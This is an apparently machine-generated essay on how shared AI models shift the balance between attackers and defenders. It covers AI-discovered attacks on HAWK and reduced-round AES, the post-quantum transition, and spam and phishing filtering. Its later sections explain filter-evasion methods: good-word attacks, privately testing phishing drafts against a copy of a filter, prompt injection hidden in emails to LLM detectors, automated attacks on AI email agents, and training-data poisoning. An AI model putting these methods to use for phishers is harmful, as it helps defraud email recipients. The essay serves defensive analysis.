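Not every new idea changes the exponent. In July 2026 Anthropic also published an attack on a weakened AES with 7 of its 10 rounds. Earlier attacks had to guess one of 256 values at one stage. Mythos Preview found a way to avoid the guess, which made the attack 200 to 800 times faster, equivalent to shortening the key by 8 to 10 bits. The attack still takes about 2^89 operations, and the attacker first has to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. The full cipher has three more rounds, and a defender with a faster computer could add others.

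### HAWK

The same announcement described a much more damaging attack. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, of the kind a bank could use to sign its emails. Its designers, who include Léo Ducas of Leiden University, wanted it to resist quantum computers and run very efficiently.

HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions. It disguises a highly structured lattice. Breaking HAWK means recognizing that two lattices are the same shape seen in different ways, which is called the lattice isomorphism problem.

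NIST, which sets US cryptographic standards, asked for new signature schemes in 2022. Its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists HAWK among the nine still under consideration on May 14. In a mailing-list discussion, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), John Preuß Mattsson quoted NIST's reservation that HAWK rested on "relatively novel security assumptions".

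An Anthropic researcher then set Mythos Preview to work on it. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly helped with project management, such as keeping track of ideas. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and sent each other messages. Mathematicians had already proved that efficiently finding a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible. One copy considered the key idea but rejected it too early. A second copy worked out how to use it, and the two eventually agreed that they had an attack.

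Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in usage fees. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a challenge, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company, a cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the public post. By then, the designers had had weeks to assess the attack. Encryption Consulting dates the withdrawal to July 29 and says eight candidates remain.

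HAWK's designers could have doubled the key size, as the key-length argument suggests. Ducas said that HAWK can still be used securely, but not efficiently enough to compete, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Longer keys require little extra computation for AES, but they would have removed HAWK's main advantage, its efficiency.

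Defenders lost a candidate and some years of work to the attack, but no one had to replace anything, because nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. NIST holds its competitions partly to find such weaknesses. An earlier candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

### What equal access would have meant for HAWK

Anthropic had Mythos Preview and most attackers didn't, so this was another head start. If everyone had been able to use the model in May, a spy agency could have found the same attack, kept it secret, and hoped that HAWK would become a standard. But that plan would have failed if even one honest researcher had found the attack and published it.

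This reverses the saying that attackers need to succeed only once. Before a system goes into use, the attacker needs every honest searcher to miss the attack, so defenders need only one success. If ten university teams each had an independent 20% chance of finding the attack, the chance that all ten missed it would be about 11%. Teams that use the same model would tend to miss the same things, so the real chance could be higher. But an attacker with that model would probably miss them too.

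Other people were already close to finding the attack. Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had nearly worked, and Daan van Gent, who had studied attacks on HAWK with a colleague, thought only "one modest step" had been missing. Leiden University reports that a person reached similar results later that week. This suggests that someone would have found the attack anyway, but the evidence is weaker if that person already knew an attack existed.

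But equal access to the model wouldn't have meant equal results. At first Mythos Preview made no serious attempt to improve on the best attacks on AES, because it treated the task as impossible. Researchers had to keep telling it to look for something new. Intelligence agencies can also afford $100,000 per attack more easily than small university groups can, at least until the price falls.

### Checking a claimed break

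Attackers and defenders can check an attack like the one on HAWK in the same way and with the same effort. They generate a key, run the attack, and see whether it recovers the key. The defender's response also needed little testing, because withdrawing a candidate can't break a system in use the way a bad patch can.

Attacks that nobody can run are much harder to check. Mythos Preview took about a week to find the attack on 7-round AES, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They weren't experts in cryptography, so specialists might have been faster. Green warns that models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. A machine-checked proof helps only if the theorem accurately states the claim being checked.

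A thief can ignore this problem, since an attack that takes 2^89 operations is impractical even if the mathematics is correct. Defenders have to take a theoretical attack seriously because it may be the first sign that they will need to replace a system years from now. They therefore have to check more claims than attackers do, including those that take the most work. They also have to judge whether a system has no practical attack, which no test can establish.

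### Weaknesses in cryptography that people use

In December 2026, governments and AI companies announced weaknesses in systems already in use. On December 2 the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

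Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement on December 5. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that secure the internet. The weaknesses are as old as the methods, and NIST's post-quantum standards don't share them. The companies promptly told the US government. They have restricted access to the findings, are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography.

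The official statements don't specify which algorithms are affected or how much work an attack would take. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators of sensitive government systems to remove several encryption methods, but Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance doesn't describe any of them as broken or weakened. For systems that can't switch yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

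Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. This may be because an attack takes more resources than criminals have, or only because they don't know the method.

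Attackers with equal access to the unreleased models could have looked for the same weaknesses. Defenders could have found them too, but that wouldn't have been enough. The designers of HAWK could protect everyone by withdrawing it, while a bank that learns of a weakness in its encryption has to replace that encryption, and so does everyone it exchanges data with. Keeping a weakness secret therefore helps defenders more in the bank's case than it did with HAWK.

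It is uncertain how long the secret will last. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, so a third may well do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI note that "American labs are not the only research labs". Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of June 2027, less than seven months after the statement. If open models lag behind closed ones in mathematics by 4 to 7 months, as AISI found for hacking, attackers could have models this good before most organizations have switched. However, that lag would start only when comparable closed models came out.

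The secrecy also prevents most defenders from checking the claim. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes outsiders piecing together "breadcrumbs" and worries that panic will lead to rushed, expensive upgrades. Someone with a practical attack can prove that it works without revealing how, for instance by finding the secret key that matches a public key chosen by an outsider. If the attack is still too slow to run, no such proof is possible, and other people have to trust the experts who have seen it.

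Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to use them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. If a spy agency did have such a secret, a model that let everyone find it would help defenders. The agency already had the attack, but defenders would learn that they needed to switch.

### Why replacement takes years

Defenders were lucky that post-quantum standards already existed. NIST began choosing them in 2016 and published the first three in August 2024, according to *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a project of NIST's NCCoE. If the work had started after the discovery, defenders would have had nothing trustworthy to switch to.

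*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) discusses what still has to change after a standard is published: network protocols, software libraries, cryptographic hardware, the systems that certify keys, and the applications that run on top. Many of these depend on each other. For example, a browser can't use a new method with a website that doesn't support it, so each side may have to keep the old method until the other is ready.

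AI may help programmers find and rewrite old code, but it can't replace a chip in a satellite or a payment terminal. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the NSA has said new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all the government's national security systems. By comparison, the median patch gap for a serious software flaw was 43 days in Verizon's data.

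The official deadlines reflect this. In June 2026 a US executive order required government agencies to finish the switch by 2035, with earlier dates for their most important systems. NIST's October timetable discourages RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two common public-key methods, after 2030. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that the timetable applies to every approved key size. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that NIST will forbid such methods after 2035.

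That timetable lasted about five weeks. On December 3, NIST (2026) told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch, starting with high-risk and critical systems, and Soghoian reports that NIST will soon publish earlier deadlines. Britain's NCSC also urged organizations to act but kept its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030.

Some users will switch to post-quantum cryptography without noticing. Whitehouse said that about 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that devices with automatic updates will get it too. But the traffic figure doesn't measure how many systems have switched, because a few large websites can account for much of the traffic. A hospital's old scanner accounts for almost none, and the hospital may replace it last.

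The new standards also depend on unproved assumptions. On November 30 Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics of lattices, which some of the standards rely on. According to Matishak and Martin, the company said the results have no practical consequences today but lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. NIST assessed the work and remains confident in its standards.

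Organizations can hedge by combining an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both to get the key. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that both failed would be 1%. The combination helps less if one is already weak, because the other then provides nearly all the protection.

### Recorded messages

Even a fast switch protects only messages sent afterwards. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until a better attack or computer can decrypt it. The US agencies warned about this risk from quantum computers in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023). In December 2026, the NSA said in a press release that adversaries were "already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026).

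The cryptographer Michele Mosca summed up the danger in an inequality:

x + y > z

Here x is how many years the information must stay secret, y is how many years the switch takes, and z is how many years pass before attackers can break the old method. If the inequality holds, some secrets will come out too soon. Suppose the clinics' test results must stay private for 20 years, the clinics take 5 years to switch, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption 10 years from now. Results sent today will be readable 10 years too soon, and those sent just before the switch will be readable 15 years too soon.

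The clinic can encrypt its own copy of the results again, but it can't reach the copy the attacker recorded. Forward secrecy doesn't protect that recording either, because this attacker breaks the mathematics behind the encryption instead of stealing a key.

Ten extra key bits offset a 1,024-fold faster search only for messages encrypted with the longer key. The sender has to choose a key that will withstand the next 20 years of computers and ideas, while the attacker can wait and use the best model that appears in that time. If both sides get the same model in 2030, the attacker can use it to try to decrypt messages from 2026, but the defender can use it only to protect new ones.

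This is less of a problem for signatures. A browser checks a website's signature when it connects, so someone who learns to forge that signature in 2036 can't impersonate the website in 2026. That is probably one reason the US executive order gives the most important systems until 2030 to change how they agree on keys, but until 2031 to change their signatures.

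## Spam and phishing filters: when the attacker can test against the same model

Anyone with an exact copy of a spam filter can test a message on it before sending, and so learn whether the message will get through. A cipher can stay secure even when the attacker has its full description, because the key is still secret, but a spam filter may have no equivalent of a key. The email provider also has to put its filter in place first, so the sender can then write a message to suit it.

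### How a filter weighs words

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a simple statistical filter. The programmer Paul Graham collected about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and counted how often each word appeared in each pile. "Madam" appeared only in spam, so the filter gave any message containing it a 99% probability of being spam. "Describe" appeared only in legitimate mail and got 1%. The filter picks the 15 words in a message whose probabilities are furthest from 50% and combines them. For two words with probabilities p and q, the formula is

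probability of spam = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

If "madam" is the only telling word in a message, the spam probability is 99%. Adding "describe" lowers it to 50%, and adding a second word rated 1%, such as "continuation", lowers it to 1%. Graham's filter blocks anything above 90%, so one well-chosen word is enough to get this message through. Most spam contains many incriminating words and needs more innocent ones to offset them.

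The filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. Graham then asked how well it would do "if the spammers knew exactly what you were doing". He thought they would have to make their messages look like the user's ordinary mail, which is hard in a sales pitch. He also wanted each user's filter to learn from that user's own mail. Graham often got email about the programming language Lisp, and no spam mentioned it, so "Lisp" worked as a kind of password for reaching him. In terms of Kerckhoffs's principle, the user's private mailbox is the key, though a weak one, because many people's mail contains the same innocent words.

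### Senders who adapt

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which the sender knows the filter's exact word probabilities. They tested this approach on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of which were spam.

| What the sender does | What the filter expects | Spam missed, out of 481 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the original message | Original messages | 94 |
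| Adds up to 20 words | Original messages | 481 |
| Adds up to 20 words | Added words | 93 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | Original messages | 408 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | Synonyms | 164 |

For each message, the improved filter identifies the spam messages that a sender could have altered to produce it, and counts those possibilities as evidence of spam. It performed as well on spam with added words as the ordinary filter had on unaltered spam.

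In this experiment, whichever side moves last does better. The sender defeats a filter that doesn't account for changes, and the filter recovers once it accounts for the sender's trick. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep responding to each other. In one version, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels as words became more or less useful to the sender.

A sender can also learn a filter's weak points without a copy of it. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Their imagined spammer sends test messages to an account they hold with the provider. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and changes one word at a time until the two are almost identical but still get different results. The spammer then adds words from a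 dictionary, one at a time, to the message that is only just blocked. Any word that gets it through is a "good word".

After about 62,000 tests against a filter similar to Graham's, a spammer could get half of all blocked spam through by adding 29 "good words", which the filter associates with legitimate email. A spammer who ran no tests and relied on public word lists needed 112. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers already did this.

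These attacks cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63 to 99.9%. Lowd and Meek then retrained the filters on some of the altered messages, and the filters again blocked almost exactly as much spam as before the attacks. But the test ended there, without the spammer responding to the retraining. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek asked whether what a spammer learns about a filter today would be useful tomorrow, and left the question open.

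### Testing in private

Testing a filter through an account takes effort, and the provider can notice the tests. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million past a filter, but thought 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A sender with a copy of the filter can run as many tests as the computer allows, without the provider seeing them.

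Suppose a language model writes many versions of a fraudulent email, and the filter lets through 1 in 100. A sender without a copy of the filter who sends 100 independent drafts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, but the provider sees about 99 failed attempts. A sender with an exact copy tests the drafts privately and sends only one that passes, so the provider's filter stops none of the messages sent, even though it would still reject 99% of the drafts.

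A sender's copy of the spam filter doesn't have to be exact to be useful. If the sender sends only drafts that pass the copy, and half of those also pass the real filter, the share of sent messages that get through rises from 1% to 50%.

The remaining cost is writing the drafts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues paid about four cents for each personalized phishing email, including the AI's research on the recipient. In their tests 54% of recipients clicked, and they assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payoff of $136, which makes a delivered email worth about $1.70. If a filter passed 1 draft in 100, each delivered email would have taken about 100 drafts, costing $4, so the fraud would have been unprofitable in 2024 even for a sender with a copy of the filter. If prices have since fallen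 tenfold a year, as they did earlier in the decade, 100 drafts now cost about 4 cents and the fraud is profitable despite the filter. The calculation is rough because the 2.35% comes from ordinary marketing.

### Two earlier cases of identical tools

SpamAssassin is a widely used open-source spam filter, so spammers have always been able to run it themselves. In *Rules Project*, two of its developers, Loren Wilton and Justin Mason, discuss whether to keep its rules secret. Wilton had noticed that a rule posted to the users' mailing list usually lost about 80% of its effectiveness within 16 hours, yet rules that anyone could download with the program kept working.

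Wilton reports an impression rather than a measurement and doesn't explain it. Perhaps some spammers read the mailing list but few tested their messages against the whole filter. If so, equal access did little harm because most attackers didn't use it. Attackers would be less likely to skip this testing if an AI agent did it automatically for every draft.

Mason didn't think secrecy would solve the problem. When spammers started adding random text to their messages, the developers first assumed that two open-source filters had prompted it, but later concluded that AOL's own filtering systems had. Mason's answer was to publish new rules faster. He pointed out that many spammers used pirated software, which they couldn't update when a rule began to catch its messages.

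Scan4You let criminals pay to test privately whether antivirus programs would detect their malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes how Ruslans Bondars ran the service from at least 2009 until 2016. It checked files against as many as 40 products, according to Security Affairs' *Judges convict crook of operating Scan4You Counter Antivirus Service*.

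One Scan4You customer tested malware that then stole about 40 million payment card numbers from stores in the United States. The developer of Citadel, a malware toolkit, built Scan4You's checks into the toolkit so that its users could run them without visiting the website. Citadel infected more than 11 million computers.

Scan4You let criminals scan their malware with many antivirus programs. Legitimate services offer similar scans but share the files they receive with the antivirus industry, so a criminal who used one would have revealed the malware before the attack. Scan4You's customers were paying largely for its promise not to share anything. An attacker with an open-weight filter can test against it privately for free. However, the Scan4You case doesn't show how much difference private testing made, because nobody knows how many of the attacks would have succeeded without it.

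### What the provider has that the sender doesn't

An email provider can judge a message by more than its text, including how much mail a domain has sent, what other users did with that mail, and whether the message came from the domain it names. Downloading the model does not give a spammer this information. SpamAssassin, for example, checks blocklists and shared databases of reported spam, which change after a spammer has run a test.

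Heiding and colleagues estimate that filters start blocking a domain after about 100 emails and that a new domain costs about $1, so domains cost about one cent per email. A spammer who sends a million emails therefore needs 10,000 domains, which cost $10,000. In 2002 Graham put the response rate to spam at no more than 15 per million. At that rate, the spammer spends about $670 on domains per response. For the personalized emails, one cent per email comes to about 80 cents per payoff. A check on the sender's reputation could therefore ruin a bulk spammer while barely affecting someone who writes to chosen victims.

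Reports from users also work best against bulk mail. If a spammer sends a million messages and one reader in 1,000 reports them, the provider has about ten reports after the first 10,000 deliveries and can block the other 990,000. The spammer can have a model reword every copy, which defeats filters that look for known text, but the copies may still link to the same website. A fraudster who sends one email to an accountant produces at most one report, and it may come after the accountant has sent the money.

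A provider can make its filter differ from the sender's copy by retraining the model privately or by giving it different instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested AI email agents, which read and act on a user's mail, with different system prompts, the standing instructions from whoever runs the model. With the worst prompt the researchers found, agents handled phishing unsafely more than 97% of the time, while people fall for about 9 to 20% of simulated phishing emails. A poor prompt can therefore undo the benefit of a good model. Two providers with the same open model can also have very different filters, so a sender who has the weights still has to guess the instructions.

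Retraining gives attackers another way to defeat a filter, because they send some of the training messages. A spammer can fill messages with ordinary words, so that a filter trained on those messages starts to treat the words as signs of spam. Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a filter unusable. One of the researchers' two defenses greatly reduced the damage.

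Authentication stops a fraudster from using the bank's own domain, but not from registering one with a similar name and correctly signing messages from it. The provider then has to decide whether to trust the new domain, which again depends on its reputation.

Some defenders look for signals that the model leaves in its output. *Paladin* (2025) proposes training language models to put hidden tags in their responses to phishing requests, so that filters can recognize the text. This works only if the attacker uses a tagged model and the tags survive any rewriting. Models also leave unintended traces. *PhishGen* (2026) had 14 models build phishing websites and analyzed 28,121 of them. About 96% looked convincing, but only 39% worked. The pages had recognizable templates and quirks in their styling code, which a filter could look for. If the filter is public, though, an attacker can check for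 the same quirks and remove them.

### How strict a filter can be

A provider could respond to better-written spam by making its filter stricter, but the filter would then block more legitimate mail. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate messages, a company that receives 10,000 of them loses 100. If ten phishing emails also arrive and the filter catches them all, 91% of the 110 messages it blocks are legitimate.

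A sender who wrongly discards a draft that would have got through loses a fraction of a cent and tries another, but a provider that wrongly blocks a job offer or a hospital appointment may cause real harm, and the recipient may never find out. Graham pointed out that this gets worse as filters improve, because people stop looking through their spam folders.

The size of the trade-off depends on the filter. In tests on unaltered spam, Dalvi and colleagues raised the penalty for blocking a legitimate message from 10 to 1,000 times the penalty for missing a spam message. Missed spam rose from 94 messages to 165, while blocked legitimate messages fell only from two to one. Lowd and Meek set their filters to block 10% of mail labeled legitimate, although some of those labels were wrong. When they tried 5%, the filters became easier to fool.

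Better filters can catch more spam while blocking less legitimate mail. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham compared his filter with one from 1998 that caught 92% of spam and wrongly blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail. His caught 99.5% and wrongly blocked less than 0.03%. These results don't come from mail whose senders had a copy of the filter to test against.

Cost also limits how carefully a provider can check messages. *Paladin* notes that running large language models on mail across the whole internet takes a great deal of computing power. If each check cost a hundredth of a cent, a provider handling a billion messages a day would pay $100,000 a day, while a fraudster would pay one cent to check 100 drafts. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in security, describes detectors with several layers that balance accuracy against cost. A provider can use a cheap filter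 for most mail and save the expensive model for doubtful messages. But a sender can then target the cheap filter, since any message it classes as ordinary never reaches the expensive model.

### When one model writes and detects phishing

In 2023, language models were mediocre at both writing and detecting phishing emails. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues found in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) that 30 to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT, compared with 69 to 79% for emails that people wrote using a set of rules for persuasion. Four language models could recognize phishing but were often slightly less accurate than people.

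The 2024 experiment comes closer to testing equal access because Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote phishing emails and detected them. The researchers sent emails to 101 participants in four groups. Emails that Claude wrote without help got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same rate as emails written by human experts. Ordinary phishing emails got clicks from 12%. Each group had only about 25 people, so these figures are imprecise.

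Claude caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails when used as a detector. All ten it missed were among the 53 ordinary phishing emails, of which it caught only 81%. It therefore caught all 301 emails written by AI, including 101 that Claude itself had written, some with small human edits. This suggests that a model can recognize persuasive phishing emails that it is able to write.

That result favors defenders, but nobody had tried to write emails that Claude would miss. Claude could also see the sender's address and often mentioned it when explaining why an email was suspicious, so its success didn't come from the text alone. It flagged none of the legitimate emails, but there were only 18, and a filter that wrongly blocked 15% of legitimate mail would still have a 5% chance of making no mistakes on that many.

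The researchers tested their ordinary phishing message before sending it. Many email programs blocked the first version, so the team revised it until every program they tried accepted it. A fraudster with an AI model could automate this process.

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 could detect phishing with more than 90% accuracy, but that attackers could exploit such detectors with altered wording, other languages, or prompt injection (hiding instructions to the model inside the email). Graham's filter wasn't vulnerable to prompt injection because it only counted words. An attacker with the same model as the defender can test hidden instructions on it until they work.

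AI rewriting also makes phishing look more like normal mail. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that phishing written by language models was closer in meaning to legitimate email than older phishing. According to *LLM agents security duality*, such rewording weakens both traditional detectors and those that rely only on a language model. The survey also reports that detectors become more robust when researchers train attack and defense against each other, much as Dalvi and colleagues' filter improved once it accounted for the changes a sender would make.

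Researchers have since automated the whole cycle of testing and rewriting. *AgentPhishing* (2026) describes an earlier system, SpearBot, that revises an email in response to a detector's criticisms. The paper's own system, PhishOpt, attacks AI email agents. It records whether the agent detected an email and whether the agent followed its instructions, then uses those results to improve its method for attacking that agent. This extends the good-word attack from single words to whole emails. Such tests measure how well a message can fool a model, but not whether it would get past a provider's checks on reputation and volume.

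### Bulk spam and targeted fraud

Bulk spam has to sell something or link somewhere, and a filter can inspect the offer and the link. It also has to reach many people, which exposes it to reputation checks and user reports. A shared model removes much of the protection that came from judging a message's wording, but these other defenses remain. Bulk spammers may therefore gain little from equal access when they target large providers. A small organization that runs its own open filter has far fewer reports to learn from.

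To catch targeted impersonation, a defender has to determine where an email came from, which its text may not reveal. Cunningham, the economist whose four cases sort tasks by what the defender does, guesses that AI will help attackers with phishing aimed at a particular person (spear phishing).

The attacker may have private information too. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had GPT-4o write phishing emails for 180 American workers using four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace to a coworker and a shared project. The odds that participants said they would click rose by 28% with each extra level, which roughly doubles the odds from the lowest level to the highest. The average rating of how convincing an email was rose by only 2.4 points out of 100 per level, and wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were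 fake, so the study can't show how many would click at work.

A thief who has broken into a supplier's mailbox knows the right details and can send from the real address. The email then passes authentication, the domain has a good reputation, and only one person receives it, so any filter has little evidence of fraud, whichever model it uses. Heiding and colleagues found that models gave good advice in such cases, including confirming the request through a second channel, such as a phone call.

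Counts of phishing attacks don't show which side is gaining. Francia and colleagues cite an industry group's record of 1,003,924 attacks in the first quarter of 2025, but they point out that reports measure phishing in different ways and can't establish whether it is becoming more targeted. The counts also don't show how many attacks reached an inbox.

### Measuring delivery with and without the model

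An email provider could test the effect of equal access by having researchers send harmless imitation phishing to test accounts. One group would have no access to the filter, a second would have the model the filter is built on, and a third would have an exact copy of the filter, including the provider's instructions and private training. All three groups would use the same AI to write their drafts, and the provider would hold constant the share of real mail that the filter wrongly blocks.

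The main result would be the share of sent messages that reach the inbox. The provider would measure it first with the filter judging only the text, then with private signals (reputation, volume and user reports) included. If the model raises delivery from 1% to 50% in the first test but only to 2% in the second, the private signals cancel most of the sender's gain. Telling 1% from 2% reliably would take about 2,300 messages per group.

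The researchers would need to test bulk and targeted mail separately, since an average could hide a large gain for one of them. They should also repeat the test a month later with the senders' old copies. If delivery has fallen back to nearly 1%, retraining has made the copies useless, and the provider can work out how often to retrain. If the old copies still work, the senders have learned something about the underlying model that retraining didn't change.
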